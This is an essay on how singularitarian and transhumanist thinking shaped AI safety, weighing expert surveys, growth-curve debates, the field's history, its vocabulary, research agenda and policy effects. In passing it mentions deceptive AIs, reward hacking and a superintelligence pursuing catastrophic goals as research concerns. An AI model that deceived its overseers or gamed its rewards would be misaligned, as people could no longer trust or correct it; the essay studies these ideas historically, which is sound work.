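Fisher and Severini's most interesting argument is about *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's reasons for expecting human-level AI and relied on surveys of experts instead. They think the experts' answers probably came from singularitarian thinking, so the survey numbers looked respectable but obscured this influence. In the survey they examine most closely, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the surveyors had organised.

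Those are good reasons to distrust the figures, but they don't show where the respondents got their expectations, because the survey results don't include what anyone had read. AI enthusiasts were making such promises long before Vinge's 1993 essay, so some of the influence may have gone from AI researchers to the singularitarians. Fisher and Severini also quote Goertzel's 2007 remark that the "vast majority" of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's outlook. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that singularitarian thinking was pervasive in the AI community a few years later, unless it was pervasive mainly among people who went to those conferences.

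Vinge fits the strong version poorly because in both 1993 and 1998 he took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never come. Kurzweil, who has called it humanity's "destiny", fits much better.

Sceptics have also made inaccurate forecasts from growth curves. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth always levels off in an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

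Fisher and Severini reduce the dispute over growth to how fast new bottlenecks appear and how fast innovations overcome them. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and runs away if innovations grow faster. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the same question about returns, but Fisher and Severini apply it to all technology. They consider it more a matter of philosophy than measurement, and doubt that anyone will ever fully answer it. That was fair in January 2025, but METR has since begun to measure, if only roughly, how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, and philosophy cannot make that estimate more accurate.

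They also warn that believing general AI is inevitable can make it so. People who believe this want to build it first, and if enough of them do, somebody will. Vinge, in arguing against bans, and Anthropic, in explaining why it dropped its commitment to pause, both treat this competition as unavoidable.

The paper helps explain why people expect AI to transform the world, but not why some of them expected the change to be sudden. Hanson's forecasts of economic growth make him a transformationalist, for example, yet he thought a sudden local takeoff very unlikely.

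### Roots outside the movement

In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) give an insiders' history of the field that starts well before the transhumanists and divides into three periods. Until about 2000, Turing, Good, Vinge and others speculated about the subject. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to reason about AIs as rational agents that maximise some quantity. After 2014, deep learning gave researchers real systems to study, and experiments became much more common.

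Even in the second period, the work came partly from outside the movement, since AI researchers in general were also starting to model their systems as rational agents. Bostrom, for example, developed instrumental convergence from an idea in the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's writing about AI "drives".

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the culture of AI safety to transhumanism and to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really want. He thus identified the problems of wrong goals and of having only one chance without assuming that the machine could improve itself.

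People could have started the field of AI safety from Wiener's, Turing's or Good's warnings, but for a long time nobody did. The Singularity Institute was among the first organisations to hire people to work on the problem.

The field no longer relies on some of the movement's premises. Burden and colleagues summarise the classic argument in two steps: AI suddenly leaps to superintelligence, and disaster follows because almost any goal it might have would lead there. They conclude that the leap isn't strictly necessary, citing gradual scenarios such as Christiano's. They also report the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection to the second step. He notes that most possible ways of building an aeroplane would leave at least one window open, but we can't infer from this that real aeroplanes do, because engineers choose the rare design with every window closed. Developers might likewise choose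 the rare AI with safe goals. This is reassuring only if they can recognise such an AI, as engineers can recognise a closed window.

### Vocabulary, problems and policy

"Influence" can mean that people use the movement's words, study its problems, or write its worries into policy, and the evidence for each is different.

The movement's influence is easiest to trace in vocabulary. Newspapers now use "superintelligence", and AI companies use "recursive self-improvement", though more loosely than Yudkowsky did. People can use these terms without sharing the movement's beliefs. Researchers have also replaced some of them. Burden and colleagues describe a shift from "superintelligence" to "transformative AI", which refers to an AI's effects rather than its intelligence.

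*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), a survey of writing on whether AIs deserve moral or legal protection, found "transhumanism" in 15 of the publications it searched (5.6%) and "effective altruism" in 7 (2.6%). Its Google Scholar search for "mind crime", Bostrom's term for mistreating minds inside a computer, returned 33 items, at least half of which appeared to be by writers associated with effective altruism. In this neighbouring field, at least, the movement's vocabulary had not spread very far beyond its own circle.

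The movement's influence on which problems researchers chose is harder to judge. *Mind the Gap!* says that AI safety began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical agenda. It connects that paper's problem of side effects with Bostrom's superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's deceptive AIs, and oversight with the supervision of superintelligence.

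That accounts for three of the five problems. The other two, safe exploration and unfamiliar surroundings, look more like ordinary machine learning. Statisticians had worried for decades about models that meet data unlike the data they learned from, and anyone who trains a robot by trial and error wants to keep it from damaging itself. Even for the first three, resemblance doesn't prove influence. Several researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems* knew the Institute's arguments well, which makes some influence likely, but they deliberately did not emphasize superintelligence. The clearest case of influence is corrigibility, a problem that MIRI researchers and Armstrong named.

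The best-documented moment in policy came at the end of May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the warnings were loudest from the developers themselves and that "we must take those warnings seriously". He also proposed steps towards governing AI globally. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented the statement as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed. One of the signatories was Hinton, who had built his reputation on neural networks, independently of the singularitarians. The idea that AI could cause human extinction had circulated on mailing lists for decades, and it got the attention of the United Nations once people like him repeated it.

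The evidence of influence in Washington is weaker. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, finds signs of the community's influence in a Senate working group's AI plan, which included a section on safeguards against AI risks. But the plan concentrated on innovation, and senators may have wanted safeguards for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion, such as fraud or faulty software.

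Company policies show the connection more clearly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI, argues that the community's focus on catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks of the leading developers. It builds on work by Gebru and Torres and by Ahmed and colleagues. Christiano's and Karnofsky's links to these policies support the claim better than the history of eugenics does. But the frameworks also cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, which governments feared long before anyone proposed a seed AI.
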